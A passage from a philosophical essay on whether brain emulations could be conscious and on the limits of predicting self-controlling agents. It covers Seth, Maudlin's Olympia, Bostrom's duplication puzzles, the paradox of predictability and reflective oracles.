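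Seth argues, in part, that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware, but brains evolved without any pressure to keep function and material separate. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some spikes seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so its signalling also helps maintain the cell.

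Seth draws a similar lesson from what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which can't outlive the hardware it runs on. Ordinary computers spend energy to keep every 1 a 1, so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to work this way. If they compute at all, their computations probably depend on the particular living tissue that performs them and couldn't be moved to another machine.

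These facts make an accurate simulation harder to build, since it might have to include nitric oxide, metabolism and much else, but they don't show that such a simulation would be unconscious. Seth accepts that they don't disprove the view that computation is enough for consciousness, but says they make the view less plausible.

The other part of Seth's case explains why consciousness might need life. He thinks that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, such as its heartbeat and chemistry, and serve mainly to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. On this account, emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going. Even single cells work to stay alive, constantly rebuilding their own material and boundaries. A computer, like a car factory, doesn't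 make itself, and it is in no danger if the simulated blood sugar in an emulation falls to zero.

Chandaria and colleagues give the functionalist's reply that self-maintenance may be a feature of our consciousness and not of consciousness in general. Animals had to stay alive, so their feelings are largely about staying alive, but other conscious beings might have different concerns. Kanai and Ma ask Seth to say what living material does for consciousness. If something else could do the same job, life isn't necessary. If nothing else could, a digital simulation won't be conscious, and that would fit their own theory.

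Seth gives a plausible account of what feelings are for, but a program could also use predictions to keep a simulated body within safe limits. Seth would say that this program has nothing at stake. In that case, real danger must be what makes a control system feel, and his account of prediction and control does not explain why danger would have this effect. Functionalists have a similar problem, since it is no more obvious why a control system would feel anything without the danger.

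Other critics think a simulation would lack something else. Chandaria and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that biological computation differs from digital computation in two ways. It uses continuous quantities, such as flows of ions, and its processes at different scales are so closely connected that changing one scale changes the whole computation. Something non-biological might still compute this way, but a conventional digital computer doesn't. Johnjoe McFadden locates consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. A computer could calculate the shape of that field without producing it, and engineers design computers to suppress stray fields. If McFadden is right, simulating a brain would no more produce consciousness than simulating a storm produces rain.

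### What experts think

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answer was 90 per cent. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

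The 90 per cent figure covers more than brain simulations. Caviola and Saad also asked about systems whose capacity for wellbeing is at least roughly that of a typical human, so a system with only faint experience would not count. Whether an uploaded person survives is a separate question.

The respondents were not a representative sample of any profession. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and their own professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that this method probably favoured people who already found digital minds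 plausible or important.

Chandaria and colleagues show how much such estimates can depend on a person's starting assumptions. They built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. When they applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 1 per cent to roughly 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions they entered. They present these numbers as a test of the model's sensitivity to those assumptions, not as a measurement. But the range suggests that a survey's median will depend heavily on which theories its respondents already favour.

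## Do a recording, a scattered brain and a second identical run each have a mind?

If a simulated brain would be conscious because it is organised like a living one, we can ask how much of that organisation it could lose and still be conscious. Philosophers have tested this by imagining brains that are taken apart, written down or played back.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

*The Story of a Brain* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a young man with a disease that is rotting his whole body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They believe the pattern of firing determines what a person experiences, so if they give the brain the pattern it would have had beside a frozen pond, they expect him to experience looking into the pond.

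One night a drunken watchman puts his arm in the bath and splits the brain into its two halves. The friends plan to connect the halves with wires. A colleague, Cassander, objects that a single experience might require the halves to be close together, but the others ask how the distance could make a difference to the halves. They give up on wires because signals would take slightly longer to travel along them than across an intact brain, which would spoil the timing, and radio signals would also arrive late.

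So the friends fit each half with a cartridge that plays the signals it would have received from the other half. The timing is now perfect because no signals have to travel between the halves. They see no reason to keep the halves in the same building, or even to run them on the same day. More people want to join in, so the friends keep dividing the brain. Ten centuries later, billions of people each look after one neuron in its own bath and fire it on schedule.

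The project ends when a participant called Spoilar offers to share his neuron with a neighbour whose bath has broken. The two neurons are the same type, and everyone agrees that location doesn't matter, so he doesn't need to move his. But then a single neuron could stand in for all the others of its type, and nobody can say why it would need to fire more than once. Neurons of every type are firing in people's heads all the time. If that is enough, every possible experience already exists, whatever the participants do. Spoilar realises that his own memories of learning about brains could come from scattered firings too, so he has lost his reason for believing the theory.

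At almost every step, the friends ask how the neurons would know that anything had changed. This is a poor test, because even in an intact head, a single neuron can't detect what the whole brain is doing. The friends also say that if they attached a mouth, the young man would tell them he was enjoying himself. But once the cartridges supply the signals, the mouth would say this because somebody programmed the cartridges to make it do so, whether or not anyone was having fun.

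### Where each theory would stop

The story challenges anyone with a theory of consciousness to say which step ends the young man's experience.

| Step | What the friends remove | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| They put the brain in a bath | The living body | Seth, if feelings come from regulating a living body |
| They join the halves by wire or radio | Closeness | McFadden, if consciousness is in the brain's electromagnetic field |
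| They replace the connection with programmed signals | Causal links between the halves | Functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory |
| They run the halves on different days | Timing | Anyone who thinks the parts must fire at the right times relative to one another |
| They let one neuron of each type do all the work | The pattern as a whole | Anyone who thinks an experience needs a pattern of firings at all |

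Cassander mutters about "some experiential field", which is close to McFadden's view. Functionalists can accept the wires if they are fast enough. *Some puzzles concerning relations between minds, brains, and bodies* (Grush, 2016) compares them to a telephone, which lets two people talk at a distance by adding a link to the chain of causes between them. The cartridges are more like a recording of one side of a telephone call, timed so well that it fits what the other person happens to say.

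Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) explains why this difference matters to a functionalist. In an intact brain, it may be true that if neuron A hadn't fired, neuron B wouldn't have fired either. With the cartridges in place, B fires whatever A does. The neurons still fire in the same order, but they no longer carry out the brain's program, so a functionalist can deny that the cartridge-driven neurons have a mind without defending Cassander's worry about wires.

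### Einstein in a book

The anthology that contains Zuboff's story also includes Douglas Hofstadter's "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", a dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. They discuss an enormous book that records Einstein's brain as it was when he died, with a page for each neuron. The numbers on a page show what makes that neuron fire, which other neurons it then affects, and how the numbers should change afterwards.

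To ask the book a question, a reader looks up which neurons in Einstein's ear the spoken question would have set off. The reader then follows the effects from page to page, changing the numbers as instructed, until the calculation reaches the neurons that control speech. Another table converts the activity of those neurons into words. Is the reader having a conversation with Einstein?

The book does nothing while it is on the shelf, like the record of Ada in the laboratory. When someone works through it, each result depends on the ones before it, and a different question would lead the reader to different pages and produce a different answer. The scattered brain has neither of these features. A functionalist who thinks an emulation would be conscious therefore has a reason to say the same about the book and its reader together. Someone who thinks a system's parts must have causal powers of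 their own will object that the numbers never affect one another, because the reader carries out every step.

The conversation would be very slow, since going through 100 billion pages once would take about 3,200 years at one page a second. Maudlin considers a more extreme case, a machine that performs one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces. It would still run the same program. He finds it very odd that such a machine might be conscious, but he can't turn this into an objection.

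The reader might also know no physics. John Searle made this worry famous with his story of a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Maudlin has a good answer to it. Suppose the rules are a program for having a toothache. Nobody expects the man's own tooth to start hurting. If there is a toothache, it belongs to some other subject that his activity produces, so his failure to feel it is not evidence for or against that subject's existence.

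### Playing back a run

Suppose engineers run an emulation of Ada while it has a headache (if emulations can have headaches) and record every change in its state. They then build a device that goes through the same states in the same order, whatever anyone says to it. Functionalists will want to say that this device doesn't have a headache, because it isn't responding to anything. Maudlin imagined a machine that makes that view hard to defend.

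Maudlin begins with a computer called Klara, whose program is supposed to produce an experience such as a toothache. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each full or empty. He rearranges the troughs to match the order in which Klara visits them during one run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second one and joins the two with a pipe. A simple arm moving from left to right can then fill and empty the troughs exactly as Klara did, without checking what is in them.

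Maudlin's second machine, Olympia, adds a great deal of idle equipment to this arm. Each trough has a copy of Klara beside it, and a block of wood in the copy's gears holds it at the matching stage of the run. A chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water level ever differs from its level in the original run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Olympia would therefore do whatever Klara would have done with any data, so it is running Klara's program. But with the original data, no float moves and every copy stays still.

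Maudlin uses Olympia to show that three claims can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
2. Nothing has the toothache unless it is performing a non-trivial computation.
3. Whether a machine has the toothache at a particular time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone would not have one. But the idle copies don't affect what the arm does on this run, so the third claim implies that they can't determine whether there is a toothache.

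The obvious solution is to give up the third claim, but Maudlin tries to show that this has implausible consequences. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each stopped copy. It touches nothing, but the copy would jam if it ever started. Olympia can no longer respond properly to different data, so on this view the toothache should disappear. Or suppose the chains slowly rust. The toothache should stop when they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although nothing has moved. Maudlin says that brains would have the same problem. Two recordings could show the same neurons firing in exactly the same way, yet the person might have been conscious only during the first, because someone cut a connection between the two recordings that was not used either time.

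### Bishop's robot and Chalmers's reply

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues for a similar conclusion by adapting Chalmers's fading qualia argument. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Its program also has branches for other inputs, which it doesn't use while it sees only the red square. Engineers delete these branches one at a time, until the robot can only go through a fixed series of states, like a clockwork toy.

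If the original robot has a vivid experience of red and the clockwork one has no experience, the experience must fade or disappear during the deletions. But each deletion removes only something the robot wasn't using, so Bishop concludes that the two robots must have the same experience. He then argues that if going through the right series of states is enough for experience, almost any physical object will have it, by the same labelling trick that seemed to give the bucket of water a mind. He takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

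Chalmers replies that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. His argument was about someone who goes on thinking rationally throughout, so it doesn't apply to this robot. Bishop had tried to block this kind of reply with another example, in which a fault makes the robot's image memory permanently hold a picture of a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should be the same. Chalmers answers that this robot is like a blind person, whose thoughts still respond to one another. He thinks a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states would have no such thoughts and most plausibly wouldn't be conscious.

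Chalmers answers the complaint that unused abilities can't affect experience by saying that it is hard to see how any physical property does. This is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Idle parts can matter for some purposes. A smoke alarm's silence is evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works, even though a silent working alarm is doing no more than a broken one. Beliefs may depend on idle parts in a similar way, since believing that a square is red seems to involve being ready to change your mind if it turns green. Maudlin also accepts that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on dispositions more than pains do. But it is hard to believe that whether a headache hurts now depends on what would have happened if the data had been different.

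### What can a functionalist give up?

A functionalist can insist that a conscious system must be able to respond differently to different inputs. On that view, the playback device has no headache, but parts that do nothing can determine whether a system has one. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* argues that if consciousness is a matter of computation, neuroscientists will not find the neural correlates of an experience by considering only what is happening in the brain at that moment.

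Dropping this requirement avoids the problem of idle parts, but it implies that the playback device has a headache and the clockwork robot experiences red. It is then hard to find a reason to deny that the bucket of water has experiences too.

The most promising option is to require that a system's input actively cause what it does. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), this is a condition for computing, and Olympia doesn't meet it. Klara takes its next step because of the water in the trough, whereas Olympia's arm keeps moving regardless. Hardcastle similarly argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Both replies leave room for a computational theory of consciousness.

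But they also concede a good deal to Maudlin, who wanted to show that active causal connections matter as well as the right program. On this option, engineers couldn't establish that an emulation was conscious just by checking that it would give the right output for every input. They would also have to check how the computer produced those outputs. Kanai and Ma's stricter test does cover the machine's inner workings, but it depends on how the parts *would* respond to interference. The pieces of metal in Olympia's gears would change the result without changing anything that happens, so the puzzle about idle parts remains.

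### One headache or two?

Suppose the engineers run the full emulation on two computers at once, with the same inputs, so that the two runs stay exactly in step. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are. He uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two, exactly alike, and "Unification" for the view that there is only one. This is a separate question from how many people there are, since one person might have two matching headaches, or two people might share one.

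Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from ethics. If Unification is true, someone who copies a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world. He finds it implausible that torture would be less bad because a brain in exactly the same state existed somewhere else. A defender of Unification could reply that this reasoning is backwards, because we should find out how much pain there is before we judge which acts are wrong.

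Bostrom strengthens the argument by pointing out that the universe may be infinite. If so, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we did could then bring about any new pain or pleasure. Duplication also has a difficulty, because adding one pain to infinitely many doesn't increase their number. But under Duplication, someone who hurt you would still have caused a pain that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

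An infinite universe also raises a problem about evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments get 3.1. We can trust our reading if accurate readings are far more common than flukes. But under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so experiences of accurate readings don't outnumber experiences of flukes. This argument seems stronger than the ethical one, because someone who gives up Duplication has to find another explanation of how we learn about the universe.

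Bostrom also says that, under Unification, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had entered a state that no other brain was ever in, and stop at 10:34. This objection seems less fair, because a defender of Unification can say that all the matching brains produce the single experience together, so yours was producing experience all along.

### Joining the two computers

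Bostrom describes one computer that gradually becomes two, but we can also run his case backwards. We start with two computers running in step and bring them together until only a thin layer of insulation separates each wire from its counterpart. There are still two computers and, if Duplication is true, two headaches. If we then remove the insulation, each pair of wires becomes one thick wire, leaving one computer with one headache.

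The twins always carry the same signals, so no current crosses between them at any stage. The join changes what would happen if something went wrong. Before it, damage to one wire would have affected only that wire's computer. Afterwards, current would flow round the damage through the other half of the thick wire. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends on something like these counterfactual links. If he is right, insulation that never blocked any current made the difference between one headache and two. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that idle parts can't affect experience should find this as puzzling as Olympia.

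We could also join the computers one pair of components at a time. Partway through, some stretches of circuit would still be double. According to Bostrom, if a double stretch is large enough, and stays double for long enough, to have produced an experience by itself, that experience occurs twice. So at some stage there might be one headache but two experiences of the rain outside.

Alternatively, we could make all the insulation leak slightly, so that each signal has a small chance of crossing, and gradually increase that chance until the insulation has no effect. At each stage, every stretch of circuit is equally separate, so we can't single out a part of the experience that still occurs twice. Bostrom suggests that such cases could involve a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

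### How could there be 0.85 of a mind?

Bostrom's clearest example uses only one computer. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate has only a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output, and no hidden fault causes the errors. A run with 1,000 such operations would go perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts. If a much longer run, of a program that would produce an experience on a reliable computer, also happens to go perfectly, does that run produce the experience?

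A computer running a mind's program on completely reliable logic gates would produce that mind's experience. If the gates' outputs were completely random, the computer wouldn't be running the program, however closely its states happened to match the program's. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the experience appears at some exact level of reliability in between. We also can't say that only part of the experience is present, because every part of the computer is equally unreliable. He concludes that there can be more or less of the same experience, and that a system might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

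He means that a headache would feel exactly the same, not 15 per cent milder, but that there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. He also considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the computer is running the program. In that case, he says, we could use the fractions to make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise.

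This proposal also makes experience depend on what might have happened, since every gate on the lucky run did what a perfect gate would have done. Requiring active causes may not avoid the fractions, because a gate's output can depend on its inputs to a greater or lesser degree.

Bostrom thinks his result weakens Chalmers's fading qualia argument. As chips replaced Joe's neurons, his experience of the red uniforms might decrease in quantity without becoming paler, and he wouldn't be wrong about how it felt. This is a gap in the argument, but Chalmers's chips work as reliably as the neurons did, so unreliability gives no reason to expect the quantity of Joe's experience to decrease.

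### One mind with two brains

Grush asks whether one mind could depend on several brains, or several minds on one brain. He uses only living brains and normal bodies, to avoid disputes about silicon. An example would be two brains that stay exactly in step and share one body, much as the brain Yorick and its computer duplicate Hubert did in Dennett's story. Grush also sorts theories of mind into three broad groups, which would count minds differently in a case like Bostrom's.

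If a mind is just a brain, there are two minds. For a functionalist, a mind is a way of being organised, so the answer depends on whether we count the organisation, which both brains share, or the brains that have it. On the remaining views, which Grush calls "contentualism", a mind is made up of what its states represent, as in Dennett's account of the self as the main character in a story. Two brains that produce the same story about the same body could then share one mind, just as two copies of a novel have the same main character.

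Giving each brain its own body might change the contentualist's answer, because the thought "my hand hurts" would then be about a different hand in each brain. Grush distinguishes what a thought refers to from the part it plays in someone's thinking. He imagines a duplicate of himself on a planet where another liquid takes the place of water. Their thoughts about "water" play the same part but refer to different liquids. Two bodies would mean two minds if minds differ whenever their thoughts refer to different things, but there could still be one mind if only the part that thoughts play matters.

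The number of minds may therefore differ from the number of experiences. While two living brains in one body are in identical states, a contentualist could say that they share one mind, but under Duplication that mind would have two of each experience, such as two identical headaches. If the brains' states diverged, all three groups could agree that there were two minds, but they would disagree about whether the second mind began at that point or already existed.

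## Can an agent that controls itself be fully predicted from a model?

Two identical runs of a mind stay identical only while they receive the same inputs. If one runs faster, it can be used to predict the other. But telling the slower one the prediction gives it an input that the faster one never had. Several mid-twentieth-century writers argued that this limits what anyone can predict about a person, even if the person's brain is deterministic.

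Suppose Ada is at home and will choose tea or coffee at eight tomorrow morning. A laboratory has an exact emulation of her brain and a model of everything that will affect her before then. (Physics may rule out such an exact model, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) Overnight, the laboratory runs the emulation ahead to breakfast, and it chooses coffee. The laboratory can use this result in three ways:

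- It can keep the forecast secret. Ada then receives the same inputs as the emulation, so if her brain is deterministic, she chooses coffee.
- It can show her the forecast. The emulation chose coffee without having seen a forecast, so its choice may no longer match hers.
- It can give her the emulation to run for herself. Nobody has to announce anything, but reading the result affects her just as an announcement would. An accurate model would now have to include her use of the model.

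Ada is a self-controlling agent, meaning her choices respond to information about herself, including predictions of those choices. The emulation responds in the same way, so the obvious remedy is to tell it the forecast too.

### An agent that always does the opposite

The laboratory repeatedly resets its emulation of Ada, tells it the latest forecast and uses its choice as the next forecast. This fails if Ada will do the opposite of whatever the laboratory announces, because the emulation's choice will never match the forecast it was told.

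| Run | Forecast given to the emulation | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Coffee |
| 2 | Coffee | Tea |
| 3 | Tea | Coffee |
| 4 | Coffee | Tea |

The answers alternate forever, although the emulation is working perfectly. Each run correctly shows what Ada would do if she heard a particular forecast, but she would act against any forecast she heard.

We can write *f*(*P*) for the choice Ada makes after hearing the forecast *P*. An announced forecast is right only if *P* = *f*(*P*), and such a *P* is called a fixed point of *f*. If coffee is 1, tea is 0, and Ada always does the opposite of the forecast, then *f*(*P*) = 1 − *P*. This turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so neither forecast is a fixed point.

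*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) uses this equation to explain what philosophers call the paradox of predictability. The agent doesn't need a mind, since a computer program can output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red".

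More computing power wouldn't help. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to commit to a forecast at a fixed time before the choice. Otherwise, a fast enough laboratory might keep revising its forecast until Ada had no time left to react, which they say would hardly be a prediction.

The predictor may still know what will happen. Suppose the laboratory has a rule that it announces "tea" whenever it can't find a consistent forecast. Anyone who knows the rule, including the laboratory's staff, can work out that Ada will have coffee, but they can't tell her, because she would then have tea. Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor could even store the correct prediction in its memory, as long as it never revealed it.

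### Popper and Scriven

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical machine could fully predict its own future states, even under classical physics. According to Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Popper inferred that such a machine also couldn't calculate its own effect on whatever it interacts with. The machine could ignore that effect if the effect was small enough, but not when predicting another predictor, because predictors have to amplify weak signals. A machine would therefore have to stay outside the "society" of predictors to predict them successfully.

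One of Popper's arguments relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical questions are undecidable within a given formal system. Popper suggested that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers object that someone could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would make its behavior easy to predict.

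Michael Scriven introduced the contrary agent in 1965. His agent has the same information and computing ability as the predictor, so it works out the prediction without being told and does the opposite. This is like giving Ada the emulation to run herself.

Scriven concluded that the information about such an agent must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused what the information implies with what the predictor can work out and commit itself to. The information might imply, without contradiction or uncertainty, that the predictor will write down "tea" and that Ada will have coffee.

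### Why this is compatible with determinism

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictor. An external predictor is outside the universe and can't affect it. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts and can affect it. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state *U*₀ fixes both the embedded predictor's forecast *P* and Ada's choice *A*:

- *P* = *g*(*U*₀)
- *A* = *h*(*U*₀)

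An external predictor makes a separate forecast, *P*\*, and only has to set it equal to *A*. This is always possible because there are three unknowns and three equations. An embedded predictor needs *P* to equal *A*, but the initial state has already fixed both, so this third equation may be false.

Ada can't defy the external predictor, however contrary she is, because it forecasts what she will actually do. To defy it, she would have to do something other than what she does.

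Rummens later suggested that it might be better to drop the idea of the external predictor because its powers are so poorly defined. The laboratory can serve much the same purpose by sealing its forecast in an envelope. Scientists can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have hardly any effect on its orbit, but it is harder to keep a forecast from affecting a person. Rummens warns that even acting on a secret forecast could reveal it, for example if the laboratory had coffee delivered to Ada's house the night before.

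### Three explanations and a complaint

Ismael compares a complete forecast to information from the future. If someone could feed it to a contrary device, the result would be like a time traveller trying to kill his own grandfather, in that something would have to go wrong every time for no apparent reason.

She argues that no part of the universe could have enough information to make such a forecast. Past events determine a future event only if nothing else interferes. However many particles a predictor knows about, an unknown one might arrive and change the result, and no local investigation can rule this out. Relativity makes the problem clearer, because some of the influences that will reach Ada tomorrow are too far away for any signal from them to have reached her or the laboratory by today.

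This rules out certainty about the whole future, but it doesn't seem to explain why the laboratory can't announce what Ada will drink. A box with two lights would still make every announced forecast wrong in a sealed room where outside influences were negligible. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* makes a similar objection to explanations based on measurement error, since a contrary device could be designed so that small errors made no difference.

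Ismael's other explanation fits these cases better. Announcing a prediction is one of the causes of the predicted event, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction first. Once it does, it has new information and must revise the forecast. An observer who watches someone else feed a prediction to the box doesn't have this problem.

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes how Victor Gijsbers instead traces the problem to the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, we could use it to build another program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. Gijsbers concludes that if Ada can carry out the predictor's method herself, any predictor that relies on that method will fail, even one that is outside the universe and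 never announces its prediction.

Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example works, but calls its conditions artificial and denies that every case is like it. He seems right about the box with two lights, since two lines are enough to list everything it might do and nothing about it is undecidable. Gijsbers's diagnosis fits Scriven's agent better, because that agent has to carry out the prediction itself. Rummens adds that such an agent couldn't respond if an external predictor switched methods, because it would have no information about the change.

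Dorst says there is no real paradox, only a combination of things that can't exist together. He reports that Garrett and Joaquin think a logical impossibility needs no further explanation, but he would still prefer to have one. He argues that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future, so a predictor can't yet know them all if it is going to meet a contrary device. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a box with two lights, especially when the equation *P* = 1 − *P* already shows why no announcement could succeed.

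### MacKay on what Ada should believe

Most people are less contrary than this. If the laboratory told Ada that she would have coffee, she might simply have it. But the scientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person is never unconditionally obliged to accept a forecast of her decision before she makes it, whether or not she is inclined to defy it.

Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay’s Contribution to Theology and Science*, traces the idea to a talk that MacKay gave in about 1952 at the Ratio Club, whose members included Turing. MacKay had been wondering what it would be like to inspect any part of your own brain while it was working. Applied to Ada, his argument goes roughly as follows:

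1. Some part of Ada's brain stores what she believes, so its state has to change when her beliefs change.
2. A scientist records the complete state of this part, *B*, without disturbing it, and correctly predicts from it that she will have coffee.
3. In state *B*, Ada doesn't yet believe the scientist's description of *B*.
4. If she came to believe it, her brain would no longer be in state *B*, and the description would be out of date.
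5. So the scientist is right to believe the description, but Ada would be wrong to believe it.
6. The forecast depends on the description, so it doesn't have the same claim on her as on the scientist.

MacKay compared Ada's attempt to keep up with her own brain to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which howls instead of settling down. The difficulty disappears after breakfast, because she can then accept both the description and the forecast as correct accounts of the past.

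In MacKay's sense, a forecast has an unconditional claim on Ada if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. A forecast of tonight's sunset time has such a claim, because the sun will set then whatever she thinks. In a reply to the philosopher John Watkins, which Coghill quotes, MacKay said that anyone who thought they could defeat a secret forecast would be deluding themselves.

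### Forecasts that allow for being told

Critics have asked why the scientist couldn't allow for the effect of telling Ada the forecast. Fink argues that in classical physics this effect is a physical process that obeys the same laws as the rest of her brain, so a forecast that took it into account could remain true after she heard it.

MacKay considered a forecast that would become true if Ada believed it. He agreed that she would be right to believe it, but said she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. She would therefore still have no unconditional obligation to believe it.

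Coghill thinks this overlooks what people are able to believe. He always has a full English breakfast without beans. If a scientist who had examined his brain told him he was about to have it again, he would believe the prediction, and it would be true. MacKay could say that Coghill would not have been mistaken to disbelieve it, but Coghill couldn't have disbelieved it. Yet MacKay's own definition of a free choice requires the person to be able to falsify any prediction of it that he learns about.

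Coghill also accuses MacKay of a modal fallacy, a mistake about necessity. Compare these two claims:

- Necessarily, if Ada is in state *B*, she will have coffee.
- If Ada is in state *B*, then she will necessarily have coffee.

The second doesn't follow from the first. Necessarily, if someone is a widow, she has been married, but it doesn't follow that she had to get married. Determinism supports only the first claim about Ada. Only the connection between *B* and the coffee is inevitable, and Ada can accept that connection as readily as the scientist can. According to Coghill, MacKay instead treats the coffee itself as inevitable for the scientist but not for Ada.

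To repair the argument, Coghill compares two possible situations. In the first, nobody tells Ada anything, so it is true for everyone, including her, that she is in state *B* and will have coffee. In the second, someone tells her about *B*, so she is not in that state. The rule about *B* no longer determines what she will drink, and Coghill concludes that her future is open, with both tea and coffee possible.

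The repair removes the fallacy, but the conclusion seems too strong. When Ada hears about *B*, her brain enters a different state, and if determinism is true, a particular choice follows from that state too. We can't derive her choice from the old description, but her new state could still determine it. A scientist who knew what she had been told could make a new forecast and keep it secret.

### When an announced forecast can come true

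Whether the scientist could announce the new forecast depends on how Ada responds. There are only four ways in which her choice between tea and coffee could depend on a forecast of one or the other:

| Ada's response | Announced forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| She has coffee whatever she hears | Coffee |
| She has tea whatever she hears | Tea |
| She does what the forecast says | Both |
| She does the opposite | Neither |

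Rummens and Cuypers describe the agent who always obeys the forecast as an exception and say that situations of this kind generally have no solution. The table suggests otherwise, since only one of the four responses has no fixed point. With more options, the share of possible response rules that have none rises, but only to about 37 per cent. (This doesn't tell us how often real people follow each kind of rule.)

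Forecasts can also give probabilities, which makes them easier to get right. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Simon's example was an election poll whose publication changes how people vote. The main requirement is that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

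The same reasoning applies to Ada. Let *A*(*p*) be the chance that she has coffee after hearing that the chance is *p*. The graph of *A*(*p*) can't start below 0 or end above 1, so it starts on or above the diagonal line where *A*(*p*) = *p* and ends on or below it. If the graph is an unbroken curve, it must meet the line somewhere, and wherever they meet, the announced chance is correct.

Suppose, for example, that *A*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. Ada is still somewhat contrary. If the laboratory tells her that she has no chance of choosing coffee, she chooses it 90 per cent of the time. If it tells her that she is certain to choose coffee, she does so only 30 per cent of the time. A correct forecast has to satisfy

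*p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*

1.6*p* = 0.9

*p* = 0.5625

So the laboratory can announce a 56.25 per cent chance of coffee and be right.

The laboratory could also find this number by repeatedly revising its forecast. If it starts at 0.9, the next forecasts are 0.36, 0.684, 0.4896 and about 0.606. Each error is 60 per cent of the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts approach 0.5625. This method doesn't always work, even when a correct forecast exists. If *A*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the correct forecast is 0.5, but a laboratory that starts at 0.9 will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 for ever, so it would have to solve the equation instead.

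If Ada's reaction changes abruptly as the forecast varies, there may be no forecast that remains correct once announced. Suppose she always has coffee when the announced chance of coffee is below a half, and always has tea otherwise. If the forecast is below a half, she has coffee, so it should have been 1. If it is a half or more, she has tea, so it should have been 0.

Even if Ada knows the correct probability that she will choose coffee tomorrow, she can't tell from it what she will drink. If her brain is deterministic, the probability can only describe how often she would choose coffee over many slightly different mornings, or how many people like her would choose it. That is enough for an opinion poll, but less than one might expect from an emulation of her brain.

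### Reflective oracles

Randomness can help even when the agent's reaction changes abruptly. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A typical question is whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than one half. For programs that always finish, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above one half and no if it is below. If it is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

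A contrary program can query the oracle with this question about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

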